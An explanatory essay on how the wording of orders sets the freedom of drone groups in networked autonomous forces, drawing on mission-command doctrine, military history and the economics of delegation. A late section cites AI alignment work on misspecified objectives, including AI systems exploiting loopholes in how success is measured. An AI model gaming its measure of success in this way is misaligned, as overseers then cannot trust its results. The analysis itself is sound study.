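# How the Form of Orders Limits the Autonomy of Subunits in Networked Autonomous Forces

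## Command, orders and forces made of machines

Command and control is the practice by which one person directs the military actions of many. Armed forces have argued for two centuries over how much senior commanders should decide and how much they should leave to the people at the front. The argument now extends to networked autonomous forces, which are made up largely of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that share data and can choose some of their own actions. A commander still gives such a force orders, and the form of an order (what it specifies, and in how much detail) largely determines what the machines may do on their own.

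Most of the vocabulary comes from doctrine, the official guidance that armed forces write for themselves. In the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), command is the lawful authority that comes with a rank or post, and only a person can hold it, not a headquarters. Control means regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intended. In practice, this involves collecting reports, comparing them with the plan and correcting any departures from it. An order is any spoken, written or signalled message that carries instructions from a superior to a subordinate. It can assign tasks, allocate resources and delegate authority.

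Two more terms are less official. A subunit is a group within the force, made up of people, machines or both, that receives an order and acts on it. Decision rights are the authority to make a given kind of decision without asking first. An order that delegates authority hands over some or all of these rights.

The subject became a practical one for the United States in the autumn of 2026. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*. It would be the US military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*; a combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. A memo of 30 November set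 1 October 2027 as the deadline for an initial capability, though a new combatant command needs legislation from Congress, as Vincent (2026) explained in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The approved mission is mostly about building and sustaining cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. How officers should write orders for those systems remains open. (The command that U.S. Southern Command announced in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) in April is a separate, regional body with the same name.)

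### One commander, 24 aircraft, two hours

Suppose a commander has 24 uncrewed aircraft, in four groups of six, and two hours to find and track boats in a strait. Radio links are intermittent, so a group that was visible on the commander's screen can suddenly drop out of contact, and nobody knows for how long. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) covers a Pentagon programme for this kind of control.

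Each group of six is a subunit. Even with perfect links, a commander who divides two hours among 24 aircraft has only five minutes for each, too little to steer them individually. Bad links add latency, the delay between an event and the arrival of a decision based on it. If a group reports a boat doing 30 knots, loses its link and gets an answer ten minutes later, the boat will have travelled about nine kilometres since the report on which the answer is based.

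A person or machine has to decide which group searches where, which boat to follow when there are more boats than aircraft, whether a group may cross into its neighbour's area, and who covers for an aircraft that runs low on fuel. The commander can keep or delegate each of these decisions separately. If the groups choose which boats to follow, two that are out of touch with each other may chase the same one while another gets past. If the commander keeps that choice, a group that has lost contact will go on following a boat that no longer matters.

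The 24 aircraft form a networked autonomous force if they share data and choose some of their own actions. They are not necessarily a swarm, in which many machines adjust to one another's behaviour so that the group acts together without anyone steering each member. If a central computer plans every route and the aircraft only avoid collisions, the force is networked and slightly autonomous, but it hardly swarms.

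### Detailed command and mission command

Under detailed command, the superior decides what subordinates do and when, where and how they do it, and keeps correcting them as reports come in. Under mission command, the superior states the purpose and the intended result, and lets subordinates choose the method. Real orders mix the two, and theorists have divided the range into more than two types.

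The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) opens with a short story that shows two ways of commanding. A battalion commander watches unit symbols move across a computer map. He zooms in on one platoon and orders it to turn right up a draw, a small valley that looks on the screen like an excellent way forward. The lieutenant at the mouth of the draw can see that thorn bushes block it, and one of her squads has already spotted a better route 200 yards ahead. Her superiors will complain that she is slow if she obeys and that she disobeyed if she takes the better route. Later that morning, a helicopter pilot finds an enemy column on ground that planners had judged impassable. He has had trouble all day reaching the air support centre by radio, so he lands beside a company commander. The two captains sketch a new plan before the company commander tries to contact his battalion. The plan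 abandons the company's original task but keeps the aim behind it, which was to find and destroy the main enemy force.

This is fiction written to make a case, so it is not evidence about which method wins battles, but it isolates the mechanism well. The battalion commander had plenty of information about where his platoon was but none about the thorns, and a more precise map of positions would not have helped him. A commander watching 24 aircraft on a screen has much the same problem whenever a group's sensors detect something that the link does not transmit.

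Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. The U.S. Army wants the intent to fit in a brief paragraph, clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. It gives subordinates a goal when the plan fails and sets the limits of their initiative. In the strait, the intent might be to know, at the end of two hours, the position of every boat that could reach the shipping lane, because a convoy sails then. This gives a group that has lost its link grounds to drop a boat heading for harbour and stay with one heading for the lane, which an order to "track boat 7" would not give it.

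Under Army doctrine, subordinates whose orders no longer fit the situation should report the change and recommend a course of action if they have time. If they cannot reach the commander, or would lose a fleeting opportunity by waiting, they have a duty to depart from those orders while staying within the commander's intent. Before acting, they should consider whether the action furthers the intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of desynchronizing the rest of the operation. The second question is hard for any isolated subunit, human or machine, because it must estimate what everyone else is doing without current information.

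Mission command allows tight or loose orders, depending on the situation. The U.S. Army recommends tighter control when several units must act together within a short time, as in breaching an obstacle or crossing a river, and looser control in a pursuit. The right level can change within a single operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need exact timing, but the ground manoeuvre that follows needs much less. The choice also depends on factors such as the level of risk, the unit's training, the trust between the people involved, and legal and ethical ambiguity.

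### From Prussia to current doctrine

The U.S. Army traces mission command to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806 (its manual misdates the battle to 1809). The reformers had realised that field commanders often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wanted superiors to issue only the most essential orders because he thought no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force. He also thought that a commander who keeps intervening in person gains a mostly illusory advantage and takes on more tasks than he can perform. The German name for the approach, *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), first appeared in military publications in the 1890s.

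Historians dispute much of this lineage. David Stahel, drawing on research by Stephan Leistenschneider, places the origin in reforms that began in 1858, half a century after Jena. German field regulations adopted the principle in 1888, but in Leistenschneider's account it won the theoretical debate only later, and entered the drill regulations of 1906. Critics feared that wide latitude would break up attacks, and they could cite Königgrätz in 1866, where Prince Frederick Charles attacked too early on his own initiative and came close to disaster before the Crown Prince's army arrived.

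Practice also seems to have lagged well behind theory. Marco Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found that independent action at the tactical level was the exception. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at about 5%. Sigg attributes this partly to better communications and a habit of leading from the front, which let senior officers supervise their subordinates closely. German military journals had already debated between the wars whether radio made independence less necessary. Three divisions are a small sample, but the finding suggests that when communications are good, senior officers tend to make more of the decisions, even in an army whose doctrine favours initiative. The commander of the 24 aircraft will be most tempted to steer them when the link supplies the most information.

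American officers had versions of the idea early on. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman that he was to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, push into the interior and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman restated the aim in his own words, which was to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else. Grant could therefore check whether Sherman had understood him. A US Army regulation of 1905 stated the principle as a rule about the content of orders. An order was to settle everything the subordinate had no authority to decide alone, and nothing more. The regulation advised against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, or when its author could not foresee the conditions in which it would be carried out.

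Mission command is now official doctrine in both NATO and the United States. The current edition of the alliance's capstone manual, Edition F of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), lists mission command among the tenets of joint operations. The companion manual, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), has been in Edition D since August. The U.S. Army replaced two 2012 manuals with its 2019 edition, partly because officers had come to use "mission command" for a philosophy, a system and a staff function. A 2018 change to the U.S. Marine Corps manual affected only gendered wording.

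Scholars disagree about how far mission command depends on the wording of orders, which matters a great deal when the subordinates are machines. The U.S. Army describes a mission order as a technique for writing orders, but several of its seven principles of mission command (competence, mutual trust, shared understanding) have little to do with wording. Some scholars go further and regard "mission-type orders" as a misleading translation, because the German concept covered a whole command culture, including the education of officers. If they are right, a broadly worded order to a group of aircraft reproduces the form of mission command without the culture that made it work. Officers come to trust each other through shared training and experience. Engineers can test software many thousands of times, which an army cannot do with a lieutenant, and such testing may turn out to be a reasonable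 substitute for that trust, although it is not the same thing.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

People use the word "autonomous" for two different properties, capability and authority. Capability is what a machine can do without help, such as recognise a boat, plan a route or hand a contact over to another aircraft. Authority is what somebody has allowed it to do without further approval. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. An aircraft in the strait may have excellent software for choosing which boat to follow, but fly under an order that forbids it to change targets without approval. A crude device that strikes any radar transmitting inside a marked area has little capability, but whoever launches it has given it very broad authority.

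Capability grows over months or years of engineering and testing, while a commander can change authority in a minute with one line of an order. A group of aircraft can therefore gain skills from a software update without gaining permissions, or gain permissions from an order without gaining skills. U.S. Army commanders delegate authority to human subordinates according to their judgment of each subordinate's capabilities and experience, and they reserve some decisions for themselves. A commander who misjudges a machine's capability can restrict a good system too tightly or give a poor one decisions that it will get wrong.

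Under the same doctrine, commanders who delegate authority remain solely responsible for what their subordinates do, and the subordinates answer to them for how they use that authority. When the subordinates are machines, only the commander's responsibility remains, because nobody can hold six aircraft accountable for how they use their authority.

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition depends on whether a person or the machine makes the decision to engage a target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles meets the definition, even though its technology is decades old. The aircraft in the strait do not meet it as long as they only find and track targets, however much freedom they have in how they search.

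Tracking boats is slow work, so a commander with a working link can approve many of the decisions as they come up. In machine-speed combat, machines act and react faster than a person can assess and approve each step. If the other side in the strait launched interceptors against the aircraft, a group might have seconds to scatter, jam or shoot, and permission would come too late. The group would have only the authority that someone had already granted it, in the order or in the settings that went with it.

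## Three forms of order and six degrees of delegation

*Power to the Edge* (Alberts and Hayes, 2003) classifies successful twentieth-century armed forces by how much their orders specified. It focuses mainly on the operational level, where headquarters run a campaign rather than a single fight, and distinguishes three forms of order. A detailed order, on which detailed command relies, specifies the method as well as the task. An objective order sets military objectives and leaves much of the when, where and how to the units. A mission order assigns a mission and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it.

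Objective and mission orders are easy to confuse. A mission usually breaks down into several objectives, such as taking a bridge before taking the town behind it. Headquarters chooses these objectives under an objective order, but a mission order leaves the choice to the subunit, which may decide that it doesn't need the bridge.

### The strait in three orders

The commander of the 24 aircraft could write to one of the four groups, Group 2, in any of these forms. A detailed order might read:

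> Take off at 06:00 and enter sector 2 at its north-west corner. Search in east–west lines two kilometres apart, at a height of 600 metres. Aircraft 1 and 2 follow the first boat found, aircraft 3 and 4 the second. Aircraft 5 and 6 keep searching. Do not change boats or leave the sector without permission. Land at 08:00.

An objective order would be shorter:

> Search all of sector 2 by 06:45. From then until 08:00, track every boat in the sector that is heading for the shipping lane. Agree any crossing into another sector with the group there.

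A mission order could go to all four groups at once:

> A convoy enters the shipping lane at 08:00. Make sure that we know, at that moment, the position of every boat that could reach it.

| Decision | Detailed order | Objective order | Mission order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches which part of the strait | Commander | Commander | Groups |
| When the search must be complete | Commander | Commander | Groups |
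| Routes, heights and search pattern | Commander | Group | Groups |
| Which boats to track | Commander: the first two found | Commander sets the rule, group applies it | Groups |
| Which aircraft follows which boat | Commander | Group | Groups |
| Whether to cross into another sector | Commander | The two groups concerned | Groups |
| Who covers for an aircraft low on fuel | Nobody, until someone asks | Group | Groups |

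The last row shows a gap that the author of the detailed order did not intend. The order also makes no provision for a third boat. A human pilot would improvise or ask, while a machine follows its software's default, which the commander may not know. The mission order has a different weakness, which is that all four groups could sensibly decide to search the same narrow stretch of water and nothing in the order prevents it.

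### Six approaches, from most to least centralised

Alberts and Hayes divide each form in two, which gives six approaches. The most centralised is cyclic command, in which headquarters issues detailed orders on a fixed schedule. Subunits decide very little between orders and can only make up for the plan's rigidity by carrying it out energetically. The approach suits slow-moving fronts, where headquarters has time to collect reports, choose the best plan and send it out. It also suits forces with limited communications capacity, units that depend closely on one another, and officers who lack the information or training to improvise. Soviet forces in the Second World War met most of these conditions, and Stalin wanted to make all the important decisions himself.

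The US Air Force arrived at the same approach for a different reason, because a strike can need tankers, escorts, jamming aircraft and rescue helicopters, each in the right place at the right time. In 2003 its air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft across a whole theatre of war, ran on a 72-hour cycle and controlled aircraft individually, "by tail number". Planners had gained some flexibility by keeping missions on call and diverting aircraft in flight. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, an essay hostile to such planning, puts the cycle at 72 to 96 hours in the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo campaign of 1999, compared with 24 hours in Vietnam. It attributes the increase to headquarters trying to synchronise everything, which holds fast-moving units to the pace of the top level. More complicated air operations could also explain part of the increase.

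Interventionist command also uses detailed orders, but headquarters can communicate well enough to change them whenever a threat or an opportunity appears. Soviet forces moved to this approach during the Cold War, as their communications and competence improved. They prepared a set of standard operations, such as a breakthrough, a pincer movement and the defence of a river, which Alberts and Hayes compare to the plays of an American football team. Officers learned the plays at military schools and practised them in exercises, so that the artillery, for example, knew in advance where to position itself in each, and the subunit's job was to perform its part. Commanders gained predictability and an easy way to measure progress, but they sacrificed innovation.

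Subunits begin to make real choices under objective orders. In the problem-solving approach, common in the US Army and Navy, headquarters states the objectives and adds milestones, a fixed allotment of forces and transport, and boundaries that determine who may use which road. The subunit must reach its objectives within those constraints. Successful US commanders in the Second World War spent a lot of time visiting their superiors and hosting them. Alberts and Hayes think these commanders were bargaining for more assets and looser constraints on their next mission.

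British forces illustrate the problem-bounding approach. Headquarters still sets objectives and allots forces, but writes little about schedules and boundaries, so subunits have more say over sequence and method. This requires more competent subordinates. Alberts and Hayes suggest that US forces moved toward this approach during the Second World War, writing plans in less detail as every level gained experience. American doctrine and training did not change to match, probably because new units and commanders kept arriving.

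Under selective control, headquarters assigns general missions, supplies capable forces and then watches. Subunits run their own battles unless they meet a threat or an opportunity they cannot handle. The modern Israeli system is the main example. Senior commanders need the discipline to stay out of fights they can see, and subordinates must respond promptly when a senior commander does step in. The approach also depends on good communications in both directions, because headquarters cannot help a unit unless it knows the unit is in trouble.

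Under control-free command, the subordinate commander is almost independent, and headquarters mostly provides resources and information. Alberts and Hayes attribute this approach to the German army of the Second World War, especially before Hitler began to micromanage it. Individual commanders elsewhere have used it with subordinates they trusted. Douglas MacArthur, organising his campaign to retake the Philippines, reportedly told his air commander to "keep the Japanese air forces out of my way" and gave no other order. Hannibal in the Alps and British admirals in the age of sail had to work this way because nobody could reach them. Such cases have been very rare since the telegraph and radio.

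Five factors determine the right approach, according to Alberts and Hayes:

- how mobile the fighting is
- whether communications between levels are continuous or periodic
- how much information moves through the force, and how good it is
- how competent the commanders and their forces are
- how much creativity and initiative to expect, above all from subordinate commanders

The factors have no weights and can conflict. In the strait, fast boats and an unreliable link favour a broad order, but software untested against decoys favours a narrow one. Alberts and Hayes also argue that a robust network makes all six approaches technically possible, so communications no longer dictate the choice. That doesn't yet apply to a commander who keeps losing contact with groups.

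### What the length of an order shows

The comparison of British and American orders is the closest the scheme comes to a measurement. Research on NATO during the Cold War found that British officers wrote orders about one-third as long as those of American officers in equivalent commands. Both centred on objectives, but the British orders contained far fewer milestones and constraints. They named many contingencies but gave little detail on any. Alberts and Hayes do not say how many orders the researchers compared or how they selected them.

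An order's length alone is a poor measure of the freedom it leaves. A Soviet order that named a rehearsed play could be very short and still dictate every movement, because the detail was in the training. "Fly search pattern 4 in sector 2" would have the same effect on a group of aircraft. A long order may leave plenty of freedom if most of it describes the enemy or lists options. Length also depends on what the writer and reader already share. *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (Stewart, 2009) cites Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann's comparison of a commander's intent to an iceberg, with the stated part above the waterline and a much larger body of personal, military and cultural expectations below it. Officers who share those expectations can write shorter orders. The smaller number of milestones and constraints in the British orders is therefore better evidence of latitude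 than their length.

Stewart found further evidence of the national difference. In an analysis of 35 statements of commander's intent from US brigade and battalion exercises, only eight gave the higher-level purpose of the mission, while details of the plan took up more than a third of the content. In surveys about what such a statement should contain, Australian officers ranked the purpose third in importance and British officers fourth. In another survey, 30 British and 30 American army officers chose what mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80% of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, 40% chose the intent and roughly 30% the task.

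Stewart suggests that soldiers with little latitude may have less need to know the reason for an order. But the comparison is between what American officers wrote and what British and Australian officers said they valued, and people don't always write what they value. The US exercises also involved no activity by divisions or corps, so the American officers may have had little higher-level purpose to describe. Stewart considers the evidence inconclusive.

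Commanders can also take back the freedom an order gives by how they judge the results. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, had company commanders respond to unexpected changes after receiving a battalion order. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in only 17 of 32 episodes. As Stewart points out, the test seems to have been whether the subordinate chose the same course of action as the superior. A different course that served the purpose equally well could count as a failure. Engineers could make the same mistake with the aircraft in the strait if they scored each group by how closely its choices resembled the commander's.

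### Problems with the scale

Alberts and Hayes drew their six approaches from militaries that had succeeded. Without a comparable set of militaries that failed, the scheme cannot show that the form of the orders contributed to the success. It better supports the claim that very different approaches can work.

The example at the decentralised end is the most disputed. Sigg found little independent action at the tactical level in the three German divisions he studied. His finding and Alberts and Hayes's account could both be true, since Alberts and Hayes had corps commanders in mind. If so, "control-free" describes the freedom of a few senior officers, but not necessarily that of the people under them.

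*Power to the Edge* first presents the Israeli system as the best example of selective control, but then says that Israeli forces chose an interventionist approach because they feared losing control of key engagements. This inconsistency may come from the scale, which combines how much an order specifies with how readily headquarters overrides it. Cyclic and interventionist headquarters both write detailed orders but differ in when they can change them. Selective control and control-free command both rely on mission orders but differ in whether headquarters expects to step in. A commander in the strait could send the broadest possible order and then interrupt every ten minutes, which would leave the groups little freedom in practice.

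Doctrine uses the term "mission order" more loosely. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) quotes a US joint definition in which mission-type orders focus on the purpose of an operation rather than on how to perform the assigned tasks, which would also cover many objective orders. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes the Australian version, in which the superior states the result, the task, the resources and any constraints, and the subordinate chooses the method. This is closer to an objective order on the scale of Alberts and Hayes. They put British practice in the objective category too, and Stewart would add the Canadian and Australian armies, although all three say they practise mission command. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre stresses that even the fullest form of mission command is decentralised only relative to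 other styles, because subordinates must still act in line with their superior's intent.

### Two later classifications

Alberts and Hayes (2006), in *Understanding Command and Control*, replaced the single scale with three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction (who communicates with whom, and how well), and the distribution of information. The allocation of decision rights is the most fundamental because it affects the other two. A force occupies a region of this space rather than a point, because its logistics may work differently from its intelligence, and it may operate differently in a crisis than in a war. Actual practice determines this region, even when it departs from doctrine. For example, a unit caught in an ambush typically reacts before informing headquarters, and may therefore make decisions that formally belonged to someone else.

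The extra dimensions matter in the strait. Suppose two commanders send the same objective order, which allows a group to hand a boat over to its neighbour. In one force the groups exchange tracks directly, while in the other each group can talk only to the commander. Groups in the second force are allowed to arrange a handover but cannot do so when the commander is out of reach.

Alberts and Hayes also proposed three features by which to compare problems: how fast the situation changes, how familiar it is, and how well the available information meets the force's needs. Speed and familiarity are separate. During the Cold War, both NATO and the Warsaw Pact expected a very fast war in Europe, but after decades of preparation each thought it knew how the war would go and had planned for it in detail. Such confidence can be misplaced, as the French discovered in 1940. Alberts and Hayes largely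 left the question of which approach suits which problem to future research. In 2003 they had equated control-free command with self-synchronisation, in which units coordinate among themselves without direction from above, but by 2006 they held that none of the doctrines behind the six approaches went that far.

Samuels (2012), in *Understanding Command Approaches*, treats intervention as a separate dimension of command. He classifies approaches by whether commanders act as if they know more or less than their subordinates, whether subordinates use initiative or follow instructions exactly, and whether commanders intervene when the results differ from what they wanted. This gives eight approaches. In mission command, the commander accepts that subordinates know more, relies on their initiative and does not intervene. Umpiring, as Samuels calls it, differs only in that the commander acts as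 if he knows more. At Gallipoli in April 1915, for example, Sir Ian Hamilton felt unable to get involved when a subordinate's landings went wrong. A commander would also be umpiring if he saw a group of aircraft following a fishing boat and kept silent because he had delegated the choice.

Samuels describes the typology as empirical, though he derives the eight types logically and then suggests armies that might fit them. His later book (Samuels 2024) tests it on the British and German armies. The typology helps distinguish between German approaches to command. Samuels regards mission command as the German default for more than a century, but he uses "directive control" for the German habit of putting the senior commander in personal charge at the critical point. He also notes that Alfred von Schlieffen insisted on rigid obedience in the 1890s.

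### Critics of mission command and the case for detail

Many critics complain that armed forces praise mission command but fail to practise it. General Wesley Clark, whom Stewart quotes on his disagreements with a British subordinate in Kosovo, thought the US military had always aspired to mission-type orders but seldom achieved them. According to The Strategy Bridge, large staffs in Iraq and Afghanistan later wrote detailed orders that governed units as small as platoons. *Multinational Mission Command* (2025), which draws on interviews with senior NATO leaders, reports that the alliance still has difficulty applying the idea across its forces. Subordinates are partly responsible, because people without careful training tend to expect and prefer detailed direction, especially when the risks are high.

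The essay in The Forge adds a legal explanation. Australia borrowed the German idea in the 1990s, but without the German subordinate's right to vary or ignore an order that no longer fits the situation. Australian soldiers must follow lawful orders, and the essay concludes that few practise the German version. If that is right, the wording of an order gives a subunit only as much freedom as the law and the institution allow.

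Hill and Niemi object to making mission command the default. They think a decision should go to whoever best understands the situation and can still act in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Outstanding judgment is rare, so broad delegation hands many decisions to officers of ordinary ability, who will also decide differently from one another. They reject the claim that history favours decentralised armies, since the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple could not have worked if soldiers had made independent decisions inside the formation. They also think advocates overrate speed, because a fast decision helps only if it is good, and a commander can sometimes gain more by slowing the enemy down, as Fabius did against Hannibal.

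In their alternative, flexive command, control tends to move up the hierarchy when there is strategic risk, problems are complex, learning is costly and operations are few. It tends to move down when decisions or adaptation must be rapid, communications are poor, many operations run at once and reports miss local detail. They also expect automation to move control up, because a junior officer could not process information faster than the machines or intervene without disrupting their coordination. But much of that control might end up with the people who write the machines' rules in advance.

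Flexive command depends on someone recognising who understands the situation best, which is difficult. The battalion commander in the Marine Corps story, who ordered a platoon into thorn bushes, would have mistakenly chosen himself.

Even so, there is a strong case for detailed orders in some circumstances. Alberts and Hayes, who generally prefer decentralisation, recommend central orders when part of a force lacks the competence to act independently, or belongs to a military whose doctrine requires such orders. The second situation is common in coalitions. Stewart quotes a general with long multinational experience who warned that mission command is likely to produce chaos among people who don't understand it or are uneasy with it, and that coalitions therefore tend towards detailed orders. Central control may also be desirable for weapons of mass effect and in a crisis where one mistake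 could start a war. Hill and Niemi give the example of the naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, where a ship's captain might know the most about the vessel in front of him but very little about how Moscow would react if he fired.

A commander can change the approach as conditions change. A handbook from IDA, a US defence research institute, calls this ability "C2 agility" (C2 means command and control). Different parts of one order can also take different forms. In the strait, the commander could fix each group's height to prevent collisions, and forbid flights over a neighbouring state's waters because a single violation might cause a crisis that no group of aircraft can assess. The same order could leave the choice of boats entirely to the groups.

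## How much freedom an order should leave

A commander who can fix some decisions and leave others open still has to judge how much freedom to allow in each open one. What an order allows matters more here than its wording. A subunit's permitted set is all the actions it could take without breaking the order. "Follow the boat for 10 kilometres, then turn back" permits one distance, and "Follow the boat for up to 18 kilometres" permits every distance from zero to 18. The subunit sees local facts the commander lacks, such as a change in the boat's course, and picks the permitted action it rates best.

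### The delegation problem

Economists have studied how to choose a permitted set since the 1970s, mostly for companies and regulators, and call this the delegation problem. A division manager, for example, knows more than the owners about which investments will be profitable, but tends to favour larger investments than the owners would. If the owners can't correct this with payments, they can limit what the manager may decide alone, such as by requiring approval above a certain sum. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, formulates the problem mathematically as choosing the set that gives the superior the best average result, given that the informed party will pick from it by its own criterion.

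Bengt Holmström formulated the problem in work that began in 1977 and includes *On the Theory of Delegation*. According to *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), he proved that a best set exists but did not work out what it contains. Melumad and Shibano found the answer for the case in which every situation is equally likely in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991). Alonso and Matouschek covered many more cases in *Optimal Delegation* (2008) and showed that the best set is a single unbroken range when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

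If the subordinate always errs in the same direction, only one end of that range matters, so the range amounts to a ceiling. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) lists ceilings that economists have analysed this way, including spending limits, price caps and maximum tariffs.

### A worked example

Suppose a boat leaves Group 2's sector on the seaward side and could still turn back towards the shipping lane. The group has to decide how far to follow it. The aircraft may lose a boat that matters if they turn back too early, but they neglect the search if they go too far. The right distance depends on what the boat does, which the group can see and the commander can't. To the commander, every distance from 0 to 20 kilometres is equally likely to be the right one.

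Let 20 kilometres equal 1, so that the right distance, θ, lies between 0 and 1. If the group flies a distance *a*, the commander's loss is (*a* − θ)². Errors in either direction count equally, and an error twice as large produces four times the loss. The group aims at θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Here *b* is 0.1, so the group tends to go 2 kilometres too far.

The commander's best fixed order is the middle distance, 10 kilometres. The average loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. With full freedom, the group always flies to θ + *b*, so the loss is *b*², or 0.01. Full freedom does much better than the fixed order, despite the group's known bias, because the group responds to what the boat does.

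A ceiling *c* can improve on full freedom. When θ is below *c* − *b*, the ceiling has no effect and the cost is *b*². When θ is above that, the group stops at the ceiling and the cost is (*c* − θ)². The average over all values of θ is

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

As the ceiling *c* rises, this average changes at a rate of *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. At that ceiling, the average is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

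| Order to Group 2 | Average cost | Cost at *b* = 0.1 | Typical error at *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow for exactly 10 km | 1/12 | 0.083 | 5.8 km |
| Follow as far as you judge best | *b*² | 0.0100 | 2.0 km |
| The same, but no more than 18 km | *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ | 0.0087 | 1.9 km |

(The typical error is the square root of the average cost, converted to kilometres.)

The ceiling of 18 kilometres takes effect only when the right distance is more than 16 kilometres. In those cases the right distance averages 18 kilometres, so the commander would also order 18 kilometres if told only that the boat deserved a long pursuit. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) gives Melumad and Shibano's best set as *b* to 1 − *b*. The lower end makes no difference here because the group never aims below *b*.

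At *b* = 0.1, nearly all of the gain comes from granting freedom, and the ceiling cuts the remaining cost by only 13%. The ceiling matters more as the bias grows. At *b* = 0.3, full freedom costs 0.09, which is worse than the fixed order, but the best ceiling lowers the cost to 0.054. At *b* = 0.5, the best ceiling is at the middle of the scale and the group would always fly to it, so the ceiling works as a fixed order, and no freedom is worth granting at this bias or any larger one.

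The value of freedom also depends on what the commander knows. Freedom stops being worthwhile when the group's bias reaches half the range of distances that the commander considers possible. If live video narrowed that range from 20 kilometres to 4, leaving the choice to a group with a 2-kilometre bias would gain nothing, and the commander should name the distance, provided that the video and the reply arrive in time. This partly justifies the German officers who made more decisions themselves when their communications were good.

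The best form of order also depends on how likely each distance is to be the right one. *Relational Delegation* includes a case in which short distances are more likely than long ones, following a truncated exponential distribution. In that case, a ceiling is best as long as the bias is smaller than the distribution's scale parameter, which is close to the average right distance when that average is small. If the bias is larger, a single fixed distance is better. For example, if most boats that leave the sector are fishing boats worth following for about a kilometre, a group that overshoots by two kilometres should get a fixed distance.

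### Errors of perception

Now suppose that the group's sensors, assumed perfect so far, misjudge the right distance by an amount with mean zero and variance σ². The expected loss from full freedom is then *b*² + σ². At *b* = 0.1, the fixed order becomes the better choice once σ exceeds about 0.27, or 5.4 kilometres. Sensor error and a flawed objective add to the loss in the same way, so a commander who has checked only one of them may grant too much freedom.

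That threshold assumes that the group treats every reading as exact. Software that allowed for sensor error would pull extreme readings back towards the middle of the range. With a simple linear correction, the fixed order does better only when σ exceeds about 0.78. A group that correctly allows for the error in poor sensors can therefore merit more freedom than a group with better sensors that makes no such correction.

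Perception errors also give the commander a reason to set a floor, because noisy sensors sometimes make a group turn back too early. A group that overshoots never does this if its perception is perfect.

Sharper perception doesn't always help. Anesi and Seidmann show that a superior can do better with a subordinate who is unable to tell some situations apart. Suppose Group 2 can detect only which of four 5-kilometre bands contains the right distance, and the order permits only the middle of each band (2.5, 7.5, 12.5 or 17.5 kilometres). The group would aim 2 kilometres beyond the middle of the band, but the middle is still the nearest permitted distance, so the bias has no effect. The average loss is 0.0052, compared with 0.0087 under the best order for a group with perfect sensors. Given the same four options, a group with perfect sensors would often choose the next distance up. This depends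 on the commander knowing the bias, and on the group lacking exactly the information that would let it act on that bias.

### What the bias means for a machine

A manager who invests too much may want higher pay or a larger division. Aircraft have no such interests, so for them *b* represents a wrongly specified objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) draws this parallel between misspecified objectives and the economists' problem of the self-interested agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that a system may exploit loopholes in how its designers measure success. In the strait, the group would overshoot if engineers had scored the software on minutes of unbroken tracking and given too little weight to the search.

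This difference lets the commander correct for the bias directly, which company owners cannot do. If *b* were exactly 2 kilometres, the commander could eliminate the loss from the bias by telling the group to stop 2 kilometres short of whatever distance it calculated. A manager whose requests were always cut by a fixed amount would soon learn to ask for more. *Relational Delegation* points out that employees who expect their superiors to overrule them may act strategically, which wastes some of what they know. Software would do the same only if its training had rewarded it for anticipating the correction. Ceilings on machines are therefore most useful when nobody knows the bias precisely, or when nobody can correct it before the mission.

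In most cases, a commander probably doesn't know a subunit's bias exactly. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider it unrealistic to assume that a person knows an AI system's bias. Uncertainty about the bias increases the expected loss from full freedom, even if the average bias stays the same. If *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, it averages 0.1, but the expected loss is 0.02, compared with 0.01 when *b* is known to be 0.1.

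A commander may not know how likely different situations are either, especially on the first day of a war. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges each permitted set by its loss in the worst situation. By that test, the best fixed set is full freedom when *b* is at most 0.5, and a single action when it is larger. A cautious commander can add a ceiling at 1 − *b* to full freedom without changing the worst-case loss. Setting the limits at random can do better, but at *b* = 0.1 the improvement is about one part in 8,000, which is too small to justify it. If the commander knows only the largest value that *b* could take, the best rule is the one designed for that value.

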